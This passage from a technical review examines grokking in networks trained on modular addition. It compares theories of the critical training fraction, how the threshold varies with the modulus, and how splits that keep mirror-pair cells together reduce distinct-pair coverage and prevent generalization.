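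The same equations explain why learning is slow just above the threshold. In a simplified model of training, the embeddings approach the line at a rate λ₃, the third-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the training equations. The two smallest eigenvalues are always zero and correspond to shifting and stretching. Below the threshold, λ₃ is usually zero too, in which case the embeddings never reach the line. Above it, λ₃ grows on average with the amount of data, and the learning time is proportional to 1/λ₃.

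This account depends heavily on the assumption that the decoder never gives the same output for different inputs. A decoder that memorizes attaches the answer 14 to several unrelated points, so the assumption rules out memorization from the start. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, models trained on 45 of the 55 examples, far above the threshold, still memorized if the decoder learned quickly and the embeddings slowly, so having enough equations does not guarantee generalization.

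The 40% figure is also specific to ten numbers and ordinary addition. Liu and colleagues point out that it agrees with the results of Power and colleagues, but those came from modular tasks on much larger tables. In modular addition, the embeddings form a circle instead of a line, and a decoder can map a whole slice of the plane to one answer. It can then give two pairs of numbers the same answer even if their embeddings don't form an exact parallelogram.

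### The weight cost of memorizing

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network can contain two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both fit the training cells. One memorizes the answers and the other computes the sum. The parallelogram argument excludes this possibility.

A circuit is more efficient if it produces higher scores for the correct answers with the same weight norm. Higher scores lower the training loss, while weight decay penalizes large weights, so training eventually favours the more efficient circuit. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each additional training cell, whereas a circuit that computes the addition handles new cells without extra weight. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient for very small training sets and adding more efficient for large ones. Varma and colleagues call the size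 at which the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size.

They used one-layer transformers at p = 113 to test how the weight norm needed for memorization and for addition changes with the size of the training set. For pure memorization, they trained networks on random answers. For pure addition, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the scores' magnitude came from the pattern of sines and cosines these networks use to add. To produce scores of a given size, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm as the training set grew, but the adding networks did not. The required norms varied a lot between seeds, though, and the most efficient memorizing circuits needed less than some of the adding ones.

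If training favors whichever solution needs smaller weights, a network that already adds should go back to memorizing when its training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table and then continued training on a subset. With small subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They called this ungrokking. The subset contained only correct sums, so the network could have kept adding without making any training errors.

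Accuracy fell over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The researchers had predicted this. Stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more, which can change how fast one replaces the other but not which of them needs a smaller parameter norm to produce the same logits.

Varma and colleagues also looked for networks that end up partly memorizing and partly adding near the critical size, where the two methods are about equally efficient. They trained 200 networks from random weights, ten at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 cells. At least six ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy (83% in one example), a result they call semi-grokking. Many others paused at an intermediate level for millions of passes before generalizing fully. A network trained on 1,532 cells, 12% of the table, reached about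 55% after 8 million passes, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues picked this run as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it shows that 12% can be enough at p = 113, where Zhu and colleagues had classed 1,500 cells as insufficient.

The amount of data a network needs to generalize depends partly on its starting weights, so no single critical size applies to every network. Networks that had already learned to add kept a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 cells, less than twice the 534 given by p ln p. A network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 cells for the same accuracy. If only the efficiency of the final circuits mattered, the starting point would make no difference once training had converged. Varma and colleagues conclude that the initial weights and the course of training affect which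 circuits a network finds. On small training sets, the networks that started out adding also reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. So part of the data requirement comes from the difficulty of finding an efficient rule, beyond what is needed to keep one.

The account also relies on weight decay, yet some networks grok without it, which Varma and colleagues regard as its biggest limitation. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits in a similar way, and that weight decay adds to the effect.

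### Training with fixed similarities

A third account starts from the fact that a network behaves approximately like a kernel method until its internal features have changed much. A kernel method uses a measure of similarity between inputs that is chosen before training. It scores a new cell by summing the cell's similarities to the training cells, each multiplied by a learned coefficient. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Why Do You Grok?* that such a method works badly for modular addition unless the training set contains at least a constant fraction of the table.

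The proof uses a symmetry called permutation equivariance. The operands and answers enter as one-hot symbols, and the initial weights are independent random draws. If we shuffle the names of the left operands, the right operands and the answers before training, we therefore get the same distribution of trained networks with the names shuffled. This makes learning addition exactly as hard, on average, as learning a randomly renamed version of it. But a kernel method with n training cells can only combine n similarity functions, which don't depend on the version being learned. These functions cannot approximate all the renamed tables well unless n is comparable to the size of the whole table.

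Under the theorem, there is a constant C such that training on fewer than C·p² cells leaves the expected squared error at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. The theorem does not give a value for C, so it does not determine whether the threshold is 5% or 40% of the p² cells. It also bounds squared error, not accuracy. A network can have a large squared error and still give the correct answer the highest score, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave a matching result for accuracy as an open problem.

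The obstacle to generalization is that the similarities are fixed before training. Permutation equivariance alone doesn't prevent generalization, since ordinary gradient descent has the same symmetry throughout training, even in runs that generalize. In the experiments, the similarities barely changed until the network had fitted its training cells, and then changed drastically. Starting with smaller weights forced the network to change its features before it could fit the training set. This shortened or removed the delay between memorizing and generalizing, but slowed learning overall.

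For the later phase, Mohamadi and colleagues prove that networks can generalize from less data if their largest weight stays small. They study two versions of the task, using a two-layer network that squares the values in its hidden layer. In the regression version, the network judges whether a + b = c for a given triple, so there are p³ possible examples. The classification version is the usual one, with p² possible examples.

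| Version | Possible examples | Needed with fixed similarities | Enough with bounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | p³ | a constant fraction of p³ | about p² |
| Classification | p² | a constant fraction of p² | about p^(5/3) |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For classification, the share of wrong answers is at most about √(p^(5/3)/n). This bound applies to networks that fit all their training cells and separate right from wrong answers about as clearly as their largest weight allows.

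At p = 97, p^(5/3) is 2,048 cells, or 22% of the table. This looks close to the thresholds in experiments, possibly by coincidence. The bound describes how the data requirement grows with p and can't supply a threshold for one modulus. If we set the missing constant to 1 and ignore the logarithms, the bound on the error rate is still 47% when n is the entire table. The bound also gives an amount of data that is enough, but doesn't prove that a network with less must memorize. Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks on between 2p^1.5 and 2p^(5/3) cells for six moduli from 113 to 613, and they interpret the results as support for the p^(5/3) rate.

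### Where the accounts differ

In all three accounts, more data favours adding over memorizing. They differ on why a small training set fails.

These explanations differ most clearly on ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule loses it after further training on a smaller training set. In Liu and colleagues' account, evenly spaced embeddings satisfy the equation for every possible parallelogram. Removing training examples only removes equations, so nothing in their simplified model of training would push a network away from a rule it already had. Varma and colleagues predicted that the network would lose the rule, and it did. The bounds of Mohamadi and colleagues are compatible with either outcome, because they guarantee generalization only above a certain amount of data.

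The accounts also differ on the role of the weight norm. If weight decay works by penalizing memorization, one might expect the weights to shrink before the network can generalize. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, tested this by training on 20% of the table for modulus 117 and periodically rescaling the weights to keep their norm roughly constant over a million steps. These networks generalized quickly and consistently across seeds, while networks whose norm could vary needed strong weight decay to do the same.

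Lyle and colleagues attribute the result to the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Shrinking the weights or increasing the ordinary learning rate raises it. Their explanation fits the finding by Truong and colleagues that holding the norm at a higher value delays generalization. It is also compatible with circuit efficiency, since at a fixed norm the more efficient circuit still produces higher scores and a lower loss. The experiment does show that the norm doesn't have to fall before the network generalizes.

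A high effective learning rate was not always enough for generalization. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales the values passing through the network, the networks with a fixed norm failed to generalize. They generalized once weight decay also acted on the normalization's own scale parameters. The training fraction was 20% in all these runs, so a failure at 20% can come from the architecture and optimizer as well as the amount of data.

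*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) connects the efficiency account with the idea of a kernel-like early phase. In Tian's two-layer model, the output layer first fits the training answers using the hidden layer's random features, and the hidden layer receives a useful training signal only after that. Each hidden neuron then moves towards a peak of a function that depends on the training cells. For the full addition table with an odd modulus, every peak is a wave of a single frequency, which is useful for all cells. Tian proves that these peaks remain if the training set is large enough, while too small a set replaces them with peaks that do not generalize.

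Weight decay still matters in this model because it maintains the training signal after the output layer has fitted the answers. When trained on 40% of the table for modulus 71, Tian's networks grokked with a small weight decay but not without it.

### Which tables a low-norm network can complete

The most recent of these theories, from Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, makes the efficiency argument precise for very large tables. They consider all networks that score the correct answer for each training cell at least 1 higher than any other answer. As an idealized end point of training, they take the networks in this group with the smallest possible weight norm. There can be many of these, and they may disagree on the held-out cells. Gu and colleagues prove that, for addition with any fixed training fraction, even the least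 accurate of them approaches 100% held-out accuracy as p grows.

The proof first constructs a network with a small norm that computes the whole table, using waves of only about log p different frequencies. The smallest-norm network that fits the training set can't have a larger norm than this one. Gu and colleagues then count the ways a network with such a small norm could be wrong on a sizeable share of the table. They find so few possible error patterns that a random training set almost certainly includes cells from each of them. A small-norm network with many errors would therefore get some training cell wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it fits them all.

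So for these ideal networks, no minimum training fraction holds at every table size. By contrast, Mohamadi and colleagues' lower bound for fixed similarities remains a constant fraction however large the table is. Gu and colleagues' calculation suggests, but does not prove, that the training fraction only has to be much larger than (ln p)³/√p. At p = 97 this expression equals 9.7, nearly ten times the whole table, and it drops below 1 only when p is in the tens of millions. They leave open whether a training set of p times some power of log p examples would be enough, which would bring the requirement much closer to the p ln p of the connected graph. In their training runs, the threshold fell from 33% of the table at p = 47 to 20% at p = 211. This matches almost exactly a training set that grows as p^(5/3), but two points from runs of finite length are weak evidence for a rate.

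This result depends on the structure of addition. Gu and colleagues compare addition tables with random Latin squares, which also never repeat a symbol within a row or column but need not follow any other rule. They prove that no learning method can correctly predict any fixed share of the held-out cells in a typical large random Latin square, because too many different squares fit the same training cells.

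They also trained networks on both kinds of table at p = 97. For addition, they shuffled the names of the operands and answers in ten different ways. In all 30 runs, the network memorized and then generalized, with a median final accuracy of 100%. The shuffled tables look irregular, but permutation symmetry makes them equally easy for the network. In all 24 runs on random Latin squares, the network fitted the training cells but ended below 0.14% accuracy on the rest, which is worse than guessing. A network can score below chance by repeating symbols already seen in the same row or column, which is always wrong in a Latin square.

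Some tables lie between these extremes. Gu and colleagues built tables with 64 symbols in which one part of each answer follows a group rule, such as addition mod 2, and the other comes from a random Latin square. Networks trained on 30% of such a table got the complete answer right no more often than chance, but they got the mod 2 part right more than 98% of the time. In another table, the rule covered three binary parts and the random square had eight symbols. Median accuracy on the complete answer was 1.7% when the networks trained on 20% of the table, 88% at 30%, and 98.5% at 40%. But at 20% they already got a binary part right 95% of the time, so concluding from their complete answers that they had only memorized would have missed something they had learned. Addition modulo a prime has no smaller part of this kind, because its answers can't be grouped into coarser classes that still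 add consistently.

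## How the choice of modulus changes the result

A training fraction of 30% gives a network 30 cells to learn from at p = 10 and about 3,830 at p = 113. The number of cells grows as p² but the number of operands only as p, so a larger table also contains more examples of each symbol. Under a random split, each operand appears about 2fp times in the training set, counting both slots, and each answer about fp times. For f = 0.3, the numbers are:

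| p | Training cells | Appearances of each operand | Cells per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| 53 | 842 | 32 | 16 |
| 113 | 3,830 | 68 | 34 |
| 401 | 48,240 | 241 | 120 |

### One fraction, three outcomes

Nanda and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on 30% of the table at several moduli. It grokked at p = 113 and p = 109, but never generalized at p = 53 with the same settings. It generalized immediately at p = 401, and none of the six strengths of weight decay they tried, from 0.3 to 8, produced a delay.

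They suggest that memorizing a table as small as the one for p = 53 takes so little weight that ordinary weight decay does not discourage it. When they raised the weight decay from 1 to 5, the networks at p = 53 grokked. In the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues, weight decay changes how fast the adding circuit replaces memorization but not whether it is more efficient than memorization. If that is right, the failed runs at p = 53 may only have needed more training.

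Smaller fractions also gave different results at different moduli. With 20% of the table, the network at p = 113 had not grokked after 40,000 passes, whereas the network at p = 401 generalized immediately. With 5% or 10%, the networks at p = 401 memorized and never generalized. Ten percent of the p = 401 table is 16,080 cells, more than the entire table for p = 113, so the number of training cells alone does not decide the outcome either.

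### How the critical fraction falls

The critical fraction is the smallest training fraction at which a network generalizes. Gromov briefly reports that it decreases as the modulus p grows, and infers that operations with larger moduli are probably simpler to learn. He notes that the critical fraction is hard to measure because grokking is so slow near it. It also depends on the optimizer and on how the training cells are chosen, and he expects a network to need fewer cells when the choice is guided than when it is random.

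Salah and Yevick (2024) give an example of the trend in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*. They kept only one order of each pair of operands, which removes almost half the table, and trained on 50% of what remained. At p = 53, test accuracy peaked at 85%. They then raised the modulus to 75, where the reduced table has 2,850 cells, about as many as the full table for p = 53. Accuracy was much higher, though still below 100%.

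Tian measured the threshold over a range of moduli, averaging 20 seeds, and found that the required fraction falls roughly as (ln p)/p. The training set must therefore grow roughly as p ln p, which is also about how many random cells it takes to include nearly every operand. Tian also proved that a large enough training set preserves the useful peaks. The proof gives the same growth rate, but not the constant in front of p ln p.

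The entries below compare four ways of measuring the amount of data, using Nanda and colleagues' results at p = 113 and p = 401. Each entry gives the largest amount that failed and the smallest that succeeded.

| Measure | p = 113 | p = 401 |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction | 20% failed, 30% succeeded | 10% failed, 20% succeeded |
| Appearances of each operand | 45 failed, 68 succeeded | 80 failed, 160 succeeded |
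| Cells ÷ (p ln p) | 4.8 failed, 7.2 succeeded | 6.7 failed, 13.4 succeeded |
| Cells ÷ p^(5/3) | 0.97 failed, 1.45 succeeded | 0.74 failed, 1.47 succeeded |

No single training fraction works as the threshold at both moduli, because 20% failed at p = 113 and succeeded at p = 401. A fixed number of appearances per operand doesn't work either, since 68 was enough at p = 113 and 80 was too few at p = 401. A threshold of about 7 p ln p training examples fits all four results. So does any threshold between 0.97 and 1.45 times p^(5/3), the growth rate from the bound by Mohamadi and colleagues. There were only three runs at each of the smaller fractions at p = 401, and they can't distinguish between the two rates.

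A critical fraction that falls as p grows also indicates that the networks change their features during training, because a method that uses a fixed measure of similarity between inputs would need at least a constant fraction of the data at every p.

The fraction probably falls because the rule for addition grows much more slowly than the table. The networks of Nanda and colleagues add by combining cosine waves, each of which peaks where a candidate answer equals the correct one. One wave is not enough, because it also comes close to its peak at some wrong answers. At p = 113, the wave cos(2π·14x/113), where x is the distance from the correct answer, equals 1 at x = 0 and 0.998 at x = 8. Adding the wave with 35 in place of 14 removes this false peak, because its value at x = 8 is −0.990. The networks that generalized used three or four frequencies at p = 53 and four or five at p = 109, although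 the second table has more than four times as many cells.

### A rule for choosing the fraction

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested p ln p more directly by training a one-block transformer at four primes for up to 30,000 updates, each using the whole training set. The table gives n, the number of training cells, as a multiple of p ln p. The decay column refers to the output layer.

| p | Training fraction | n | n/(p ln p) | Decay | Runs | Final held-out accuracy |
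|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 30% | 1,116 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.979–0.994 |
| 61 | 33% | 1,227 | 4.9 | 0.45 | 10 | 0.994–0.999 |
| 89 | 20% | 1,584 | 4.0 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.39–0.996 |
| 89 | 25% | 1,980 | 5.0 | 0.33 | 10 | 1.000 |
| 113 | 20% | 2,553 | 4.8 | 0.275 | 10 | 0.999–1.000 |
| 149 | 15% | 3,330 | 4.5 | 0.23 | 5 | 0.12–0.999 |
| 149 | 16% | 3,552 | 4.8 | 0.23 | 10 | 0.992–1.000 |
| 149 | 20% | 4,440 | 6.0 | 0.23 | 5 | 0.999–1.000 |

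With a 20% split, some runs at p = 89 remained far from generalizing, while every run at p = 149 ended near 100% accuracy. A second decay setting at each modulus gave similar results, with accuracies of 0.55–0.98 at p = 89 and 0.996–1.000 at p = 149. In the low-scoring runs at p = 89, accuracy was rising too slowly to get near 100% before training ended.

In the main settings, with 1,227, 1,980, 2,553 and 3,552 cells, n/(p ln p) is between 4.8 and 5.0. The researchers used the rule to choose the fractions, so this agreement is not independent evidence for it. They were studying training loss and wanted held-out accuracy to start rising after the loss had reached its minimum. In a first set of runs, accuracy rose too slowly at p = 61 and p = 89 and too early at p = 149. Before the second set, they settled on a formula that predicts the start of the rise from n/(p ln p) and used it to pick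 new fractions.

The evidence for the rule is its accuracy in predicting the start of the rise in the second set. The ratio of the predicted to the observed median start was between 0.63 and 1.34 in every new setting, which is good for a quantity that can change several-fold over a few percentage points of data. But the new runs tested new fractions at moduli the researchers had already used, so they are weaker evidence of how accurate the rule would be at a new modulus.

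The four moduli also span too narrow a range to establish p ln p as the growth rate. Between p = 61 and p = 149, ln p rises only from 4.1 to 5.0, and the number of appearances per operand in the main settings rises only from 40 to 48. The thresholds that Gu and colleagues found at p = 47 and p = 211 are about 4.0 and 7.9 times p ln p, which suggests growth faster than p ln p.

Equal values of n/(p ln p) don't guarantee equal outcomes, either. When this ratio was about 4.5, every run at p = 61 ended above 0.97, but at least one at p = 149 ended at 0.12. The modulus may not be the only cause, because the decay also differed between the two settings, and at p = 61 more of the held-out cells had their mirror pair in the training set.

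The value of about 4.8 is specific to this network and its training method. Nanda and colleagues trained a network with the same layout as the one at p = 113, using the same 20% of the table, and saw no grokking in 40,000 passes. The value also cannot apply to very small tables. At p = 10, 4.8 times p ln p is 111 cells, but the table has only 100.

### When a larger modulus needs more data

Ootani found the opposite trend, with the required fraction rising as the modulus grows. His tasks combine three or four digits from 0 to 9, and he varied the modulus M while keeping the same set of possible inputs (10,000 for four digits). This table shows how many runs grokked at different training fractions.

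| Task | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a·b + c·d) mod 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (a·b + c·d) mod 9 | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (a·b + c·d) mod 10 | – | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)·(c + d) mod 10 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These are small samples, but Ootani repeated the main comparison with ten seeds per task. With 2,000 training inputs, all ten runs grokked mod 8 for each formula, but mod 10 only four did for the first formula and three for the second. With 3,000 training inputs, 39 of the 40 runs across both formulas and moduli grokked. The modulus therefore mattered much more than the formula, but only near the threshold. In a three-digit task, (a·b + c) mod M, with 60% of the 1,000 possible inputs in training, all runs grokked for M up to 8, half at M = 9 and 30% at M = 10.

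The two trends are compatible because raising the modulus changes the number of training examples per answer in opposite directions. In a p-by-p table, a larger modulus adds cells faster than answers, so each answer gets more examples at a fixed training fraction. In Ootani's experiment, a larger modulus adds answers but no inputs, so each answer gets fewer examples.

The number of examples per answer doesn't explain his thresholds. The mod 9 task grokked in two of three runs with 1,000 training inputs, or about 111 per answer, while the same formula mod 10 grokked in only four of ten runs with about 200 per answer.

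A smaller modulus also makes some inputs equivalent. The digits 1 and 8, for example, are interchangeable mod 7, although the network has to learn this. With 10% of the four-digit inputs in training, about 39% of the held-out inputs differ from a training input only by such swaps when the modulus is 7. The share is about 10% mod 9 and zero mod 10, which agrees with the order of the thresholds.

But this explanation fails at M = 5. With 30% of the three-digit inputs in training, about 92% of the held-out inputs have an equivalent in the training set, compared with 75% at M = 6. None of the ten runs grokked at M = 5, and all ten did at M = 6.

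Ootani attributes the exception to 5 being a divisor of 10. The ten possible values of c therefore spread evenly over the five answers for any a and b, so a network that ignores c gains nothing from knowing a and b. At M = 6, the digits leave remainders 0 to 3 twice as often as 4 or 5, so a and b alone make some answers more likely. Since 10 also divides 10, divisibility may add to the difficulty at M = 10, but it can't explain why M = 9 was harder than M = 8.

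The fixed set of inputs therefore removes the conflict with Gromov's finding, but it leaves open what sets Ootani's threshold.

Changing the modulus without changing the range of inputs can change the operation. *Prime Fourier Embeddings* (2026) trains networks on addition with moduli from 15 to 385 and separately varies the range of the operands. With operands from 0 to 99, the largest sum is 198. The study excludes moduli 231 and 385 at this range because no sum wraps around, so the task would be ordinary addition. At modulus 165, only about 6% of the sums wrap, compared with almost half in a full 165-by-165 table.

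### Prime and composite moduli

Even when the operands run from 0 to p − 1, a task's structure may not be obvious from its name. For instance, multiplication of the nonzero numbers mod a prime p is addition mod p − 1 with the symbols renamed, and division is subtraction mod p − 1 in the same way. Power and colleagues found that subtraction and division mod 97 need about the same amount of data.

A study that uses only prime moduli may therefore be testing composite ones. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* uses division at ten primes from 97 to 139. Apart from the row where the numerator is zero, its division tables are subtraction tables for ten even moduli from 96 to 138.

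The same formula can also give different tasks at different moduli. Gromov shows that changing only the output layer adapts a network's solution for a + b to any reversible function of a + b. Cubing is reversible mod 113, so (a + b)³ is addition with the answers renamed. Mod 97, however, each nonzero cube comes from three different numbers, so (a + b)³ has only 33 possible answers.

Composite moduli also allow answers that are partly right. By the Chinese remainder theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, a number's remainders for those factors determine it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of 91 = 7 × 13. 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

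When the modulus is 91, a network could learn addition mod 7 without learning it mod 13. Guessing among the 13 answers with the correct remainder mod 7 would give it 7.7% accuracy on the full task, seven times the 1.1% expected from chance. Low accuracy on the complete answer would hide perfect accuracy on part of it, as it did in the mixed tables of Gu and colleagues. Researchers can check for this by scoring the remainders mod 7 and mod 13 separately.

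A trained network's weights can reflect the factors of its modulus. Salah and Yevick plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition mod 20 along the directions in which the weights varied most. The 20 answers formed five groups of four in some plots and four groups of five in another. With a different activation function, the answers formed pairs 10 apart. At modulus 21, the groups reflected the factors 3 and 7. These patterns appeared only some time after the network had grokked, so they aren't evidence that it learned one factor before the other.

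*Prime Fourier Embeddings* built the factors into the input by giving each of eight primes its own channel. The networks used the channels for the prime factors of the modulus and reached 100% test accuracy whenever the operand range was 500 or more. This shows that the separate remainders are enough for addition, but not that a network given ordinary symbols as input would find them.

Whether the modulus is prime seems to have little effect on the critical fraction. Tian found the same downward trend for prime moduli, for composite moduli, and for tables that combine several smaller additions. For even moduli, however, his theory predicts that the peak for a neuron that separates odd from even numbers is twice as high as the peaks for the other frequencies.

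The 1/p baseline for guessing also changes with the modulus, so a score of 5% is half of chance at p = 10 and 20 times chance at p = 401. For multiplication including zero, always answering 0 does better than 1/p, with 27 of the 100 cells correct at modulus 10 and 193 of the 9,409 (about 2%) at modulus 97.

### What to hold fixed when comparing moduli

A comparison across moduli can't hold everything else fixed, because the size of the table changes with the modulus. Truong and colleagues vary p from 29 to 97 and treat it as the size of the system, separate from the training fraction. At any fixed fraction, the largest of these tables has eleven times as many training cells as the smallest. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* uses a narrower range of moduli and trains on 50% of each table, but the training set still grows from 4,656 to 9,591 cells. Its theory accounts for this growth by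 measuring the amount to memorize in bits, which rises from about 31,000 to 68,000.

Keeping the number of appearances per operand fixed requires very different training fractions at different moduli. Matching the 68 appearances at p = 113 takes 64% of the table at p = 53 and 8.5% at p = 401. At p = 10, even the full table provides only 20. Researchers who want to know how the data requirement depends on p need to search for the threshold at each modulus, because a single fraction can miss it, as 30% did at p = 401.

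The search should use the same operation at every modulus, with operands that cover the full range from 0 to p − 1. The network's width and depth, the pass mark and the method of drawing training cells should also stay the same, and each modulus needs several splits and seeds. If the search includes both prime and composite moduli, their results should be reported separately.

The step budget needs a fixed unit because the number of updates in one pass over the training set depends on the modulus p. Power and colleagues used batches of 512 cells, or half the training set if that was smaller. With 30% of the table used for training, one pass takes two updates at p = 53 and 95 at p = 401, so 10,000 passes would take about 20,000 updates at p = 53 and 950,000 at p = 401.

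Weight decay is harder to standardize, because a value that works at one modulus can fail at another. Nanda and colleagues needed stronger weight decay at p = 53 than at p = 113, and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan lowered theirs from 0.45 at p = 61 to 0.23 at p = 149. If the same value is used throughout, poor tuning could look like an effect of the modulus. Tuning weight decay separately for each modulus avoids this, but the comparison is then between the best results found, so the search has to be equally thorough at every modulus.

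## Held-out cells whose mirror image is in the training set

In the small table for p = 5, the held-out cell (4, 1) has the same answer as (1, 4), which is in the training set. Addition doesn't depend on the order of the operands, so every cell (a, b) off the diagonal forms a mirror pair with (b, a), which has the same answer. For many of these pairs, a random split puts one cell in the training set and holds out the other. A network that treats the two orders alike can then answer the held-out cell from memory.

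### What a memorized list scores in either order

Under a random split with training fraction f, the mirror of a held-out cell is in the training set with probability f, except for the p diagonal cells (a, a), which are their own mirrors. A network that has stored its training answers and looks them up with the operands in either order therefore gets about a fraction f of the held-out cells right without doing any arithmetic.

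In the small table, four of the ten held-out cells have their mirror image in the training set: (0, 3), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 1). In the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, which trains on 30% of the table for p = 113, a list that works in both orders would get about 2,700 of the 8,939 held-out cells right, compared with about 79 for a list that works in only one order. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trains on 20% of the table, and its test accuracy before the jump, 19.9%, is also about the training fraction f.

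Mirror pairs also affect how much a training set reveals about the rest of the table. Suppose a solver assumes that each answer is x_a + x_b mod p, with one unknown number per symbol, whichever slot the symbol is in. Cell (a, b) gives the equation x_a + x_b = c, and its mirror gives the same equation again. For this solver, the number that matters is the number of distinct pairs. Distinct-pair coverage is the share of unordered pairs {a, b} with at least one ordering in the training set. A random split misses a pair only if it holds out both cells, which has probability (1 − f)², so coverage is about

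1 − (1 − f)².

A random 30% split covers 51% of the distinct pairs, and a random 50% split covers 75%.

If the split instead keeps the two cells of every mirror pair on the same side, coverage is only f. A random split reaches 50% coverage when 1 − (1 − f)² = 0.5, which gives f = 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29. A 50% split that keeps mirrors together therefore covers as many distinct pairs as a random 29% split, although it contains 1.7 times as many cells. A network that has only memorized would score about 50% on the held-out cells of a random 50% split by looking up their mirrors, but only about 1/p when the split keeps mirrors together.

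Thresholds from different studies can differ for this reason alone. Liu and colleagues count i + j and j + i as one example, so their 40% threshold is the share of distinct pairs in the training set. A random split of the full table covers 40% of those pairs with only 23% of the cells in the training set.

A mirror cell is redundant only if the solver uses the same unknown for a symbol in both slots. With separate unknowns for the two slots, cell (a, b) gives x_a + y_b = c and its mirror gives x_b + y_a = c, which is a new equation. How much a network loses when a split puts mirror cells on the same side may therefore depend on whether its two slots share an embedding.

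### A split that keeps mirrors together

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of split at p = 97 in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. (This is Yongding Tian, not the Yuandong Tian who derived the p ln p growth rate.) They trained a two-layer transformer, similar to the one in the 2022 experiments, on half of the table for 150,000 passes without weight decay. The network grokked with a random split.

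They then put both cells of each mirror pair on the same side of the split, which gave 4,705 training cells and 4,704 held-out cells. They did not change the model, optimizer or hyperparameters. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, held-out accuracy stayed low and held-out loss did not fall. Tian and colleagues call this anti-grokking. The same number of training cells was enough under one split but not the other, so a critical data size measured only in cells is incomplete.

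They also used the split to check two supposed signs of grokking. One is the slingshot, a sudden spike in training loss that earlier work had linked to grokking. The spikes also appeared in the runs that never generalized. The other is a concentration of the network's weights on a few wave frequencies. It was much weaker than in a network that had grokked, but still visible, so it could be mistaken for slight progress.

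The ten failures might mean that keeping mirrors together itself prevents grokking, or only that it leaves the network with too few distinct examples. Tian and colleagues favour the second explanation, as part of a broader theory about low-loss regions, the sets of weights that give a low loss on a particular set of cells. In this theory, a network groks when it first enters the region for the training cells and only later reaches the part that also gives a low loss on the held-out cells. The network may never reach that part if the training cells carry too little information about the task.

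To see where grokking returns, they kept half of the cells in the training set and lowered the share of mirror pairs with both cells on the same side of the split. They also varied the training fraction under ordinary random splits. The table orders the reported outcomes by coverage.

| Split | Training cells | Held-out cells with a trained mirror | Distinct-pair coverage | Grokked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
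| Random, 50% | about 4,700 | 50% | 74.7% | yes |
| Random, 45% | about 4,230 | 45% | 69.5% | yes |
| Half the table, 60% of pairs on one side | about 4,700 | 40% | 68.0% | yes |
| Half the table, 70% of pairs on one side | about 4,700 | 30% | 64.8% | no |
| Random, 40% | about 3,760 | 40% | 63.7% | no |
| Half the table, all pairs on one side | 4,705 | 0% | 50.0% | no |

A single coverage threshold, somewhere between 65% and 68%, separates the successes from the failures in every row. The number of training cells doesn't separate them, since runs with about 4,700 cells failed in two rows while one with about 4,230 succeeded. The share of held-out cells with a trained mirror doesn't either, since one row with a 40% share succeeded and another failed. The failure of the original anti-grokking split is unsurprising because it has the same coverage as a random 29% split, and even a random 40%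 split was too small in this set-up.

Some of these figures are uncertain. If half of the table is in training and a share r of the mirror pairs is kept together on one side of the split, coverage should be 1 − r/2. That gives 70% for r = 60%, not the reported 68%, although the order of successes and failures would not change. Also, according to the main text, grokking gradually returns as the share falls "toward 70%", but in the appendix, there was no complete transition at 70% and a clear one at 60%.

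The threshold is high for this table. Hu and colleagues got full generalization from a random 30% of cells at p = 97 with a simpler encoding, and Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. If coverage is the deciding factor, a network that can learn from a random 30% split should come close to learning from a 50% split that keeps mirrors together. The ten failures therefore don't show that networks with other training set-ups would fail to generalize from this split.

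### The same kind of split with more cells

A larger training set could distinguish the two explanations. Adding more whole pairs should help the network grok if the problem is a shortage of distinct pairs, but not if keeping mirrors together prevents grokking.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan ran this comparison at p = 61 with their one-block transformer. With 33% of the table, a split that kept mirrors together contained 622 distinct pairs, about as many as a random split of only 18% would cover. The network did not generalize within 15,000 updates, but this was a single run, and it might have generalized with more training.

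They then raised the fraction to 55%, still keeping mirrors together. This gave 1,038 to 1,043 distinct pairs, about the same as the 1,021 to 1,039 in their random 33% splits. All ten runs ended with held-out accuracy between 98.99% and 99.7%. At the start of the period they analyzed, the networks had already fitted the training set but held-out accuracy was only 1% to 4%, so the rise was delayed, as in ordinary grokking.

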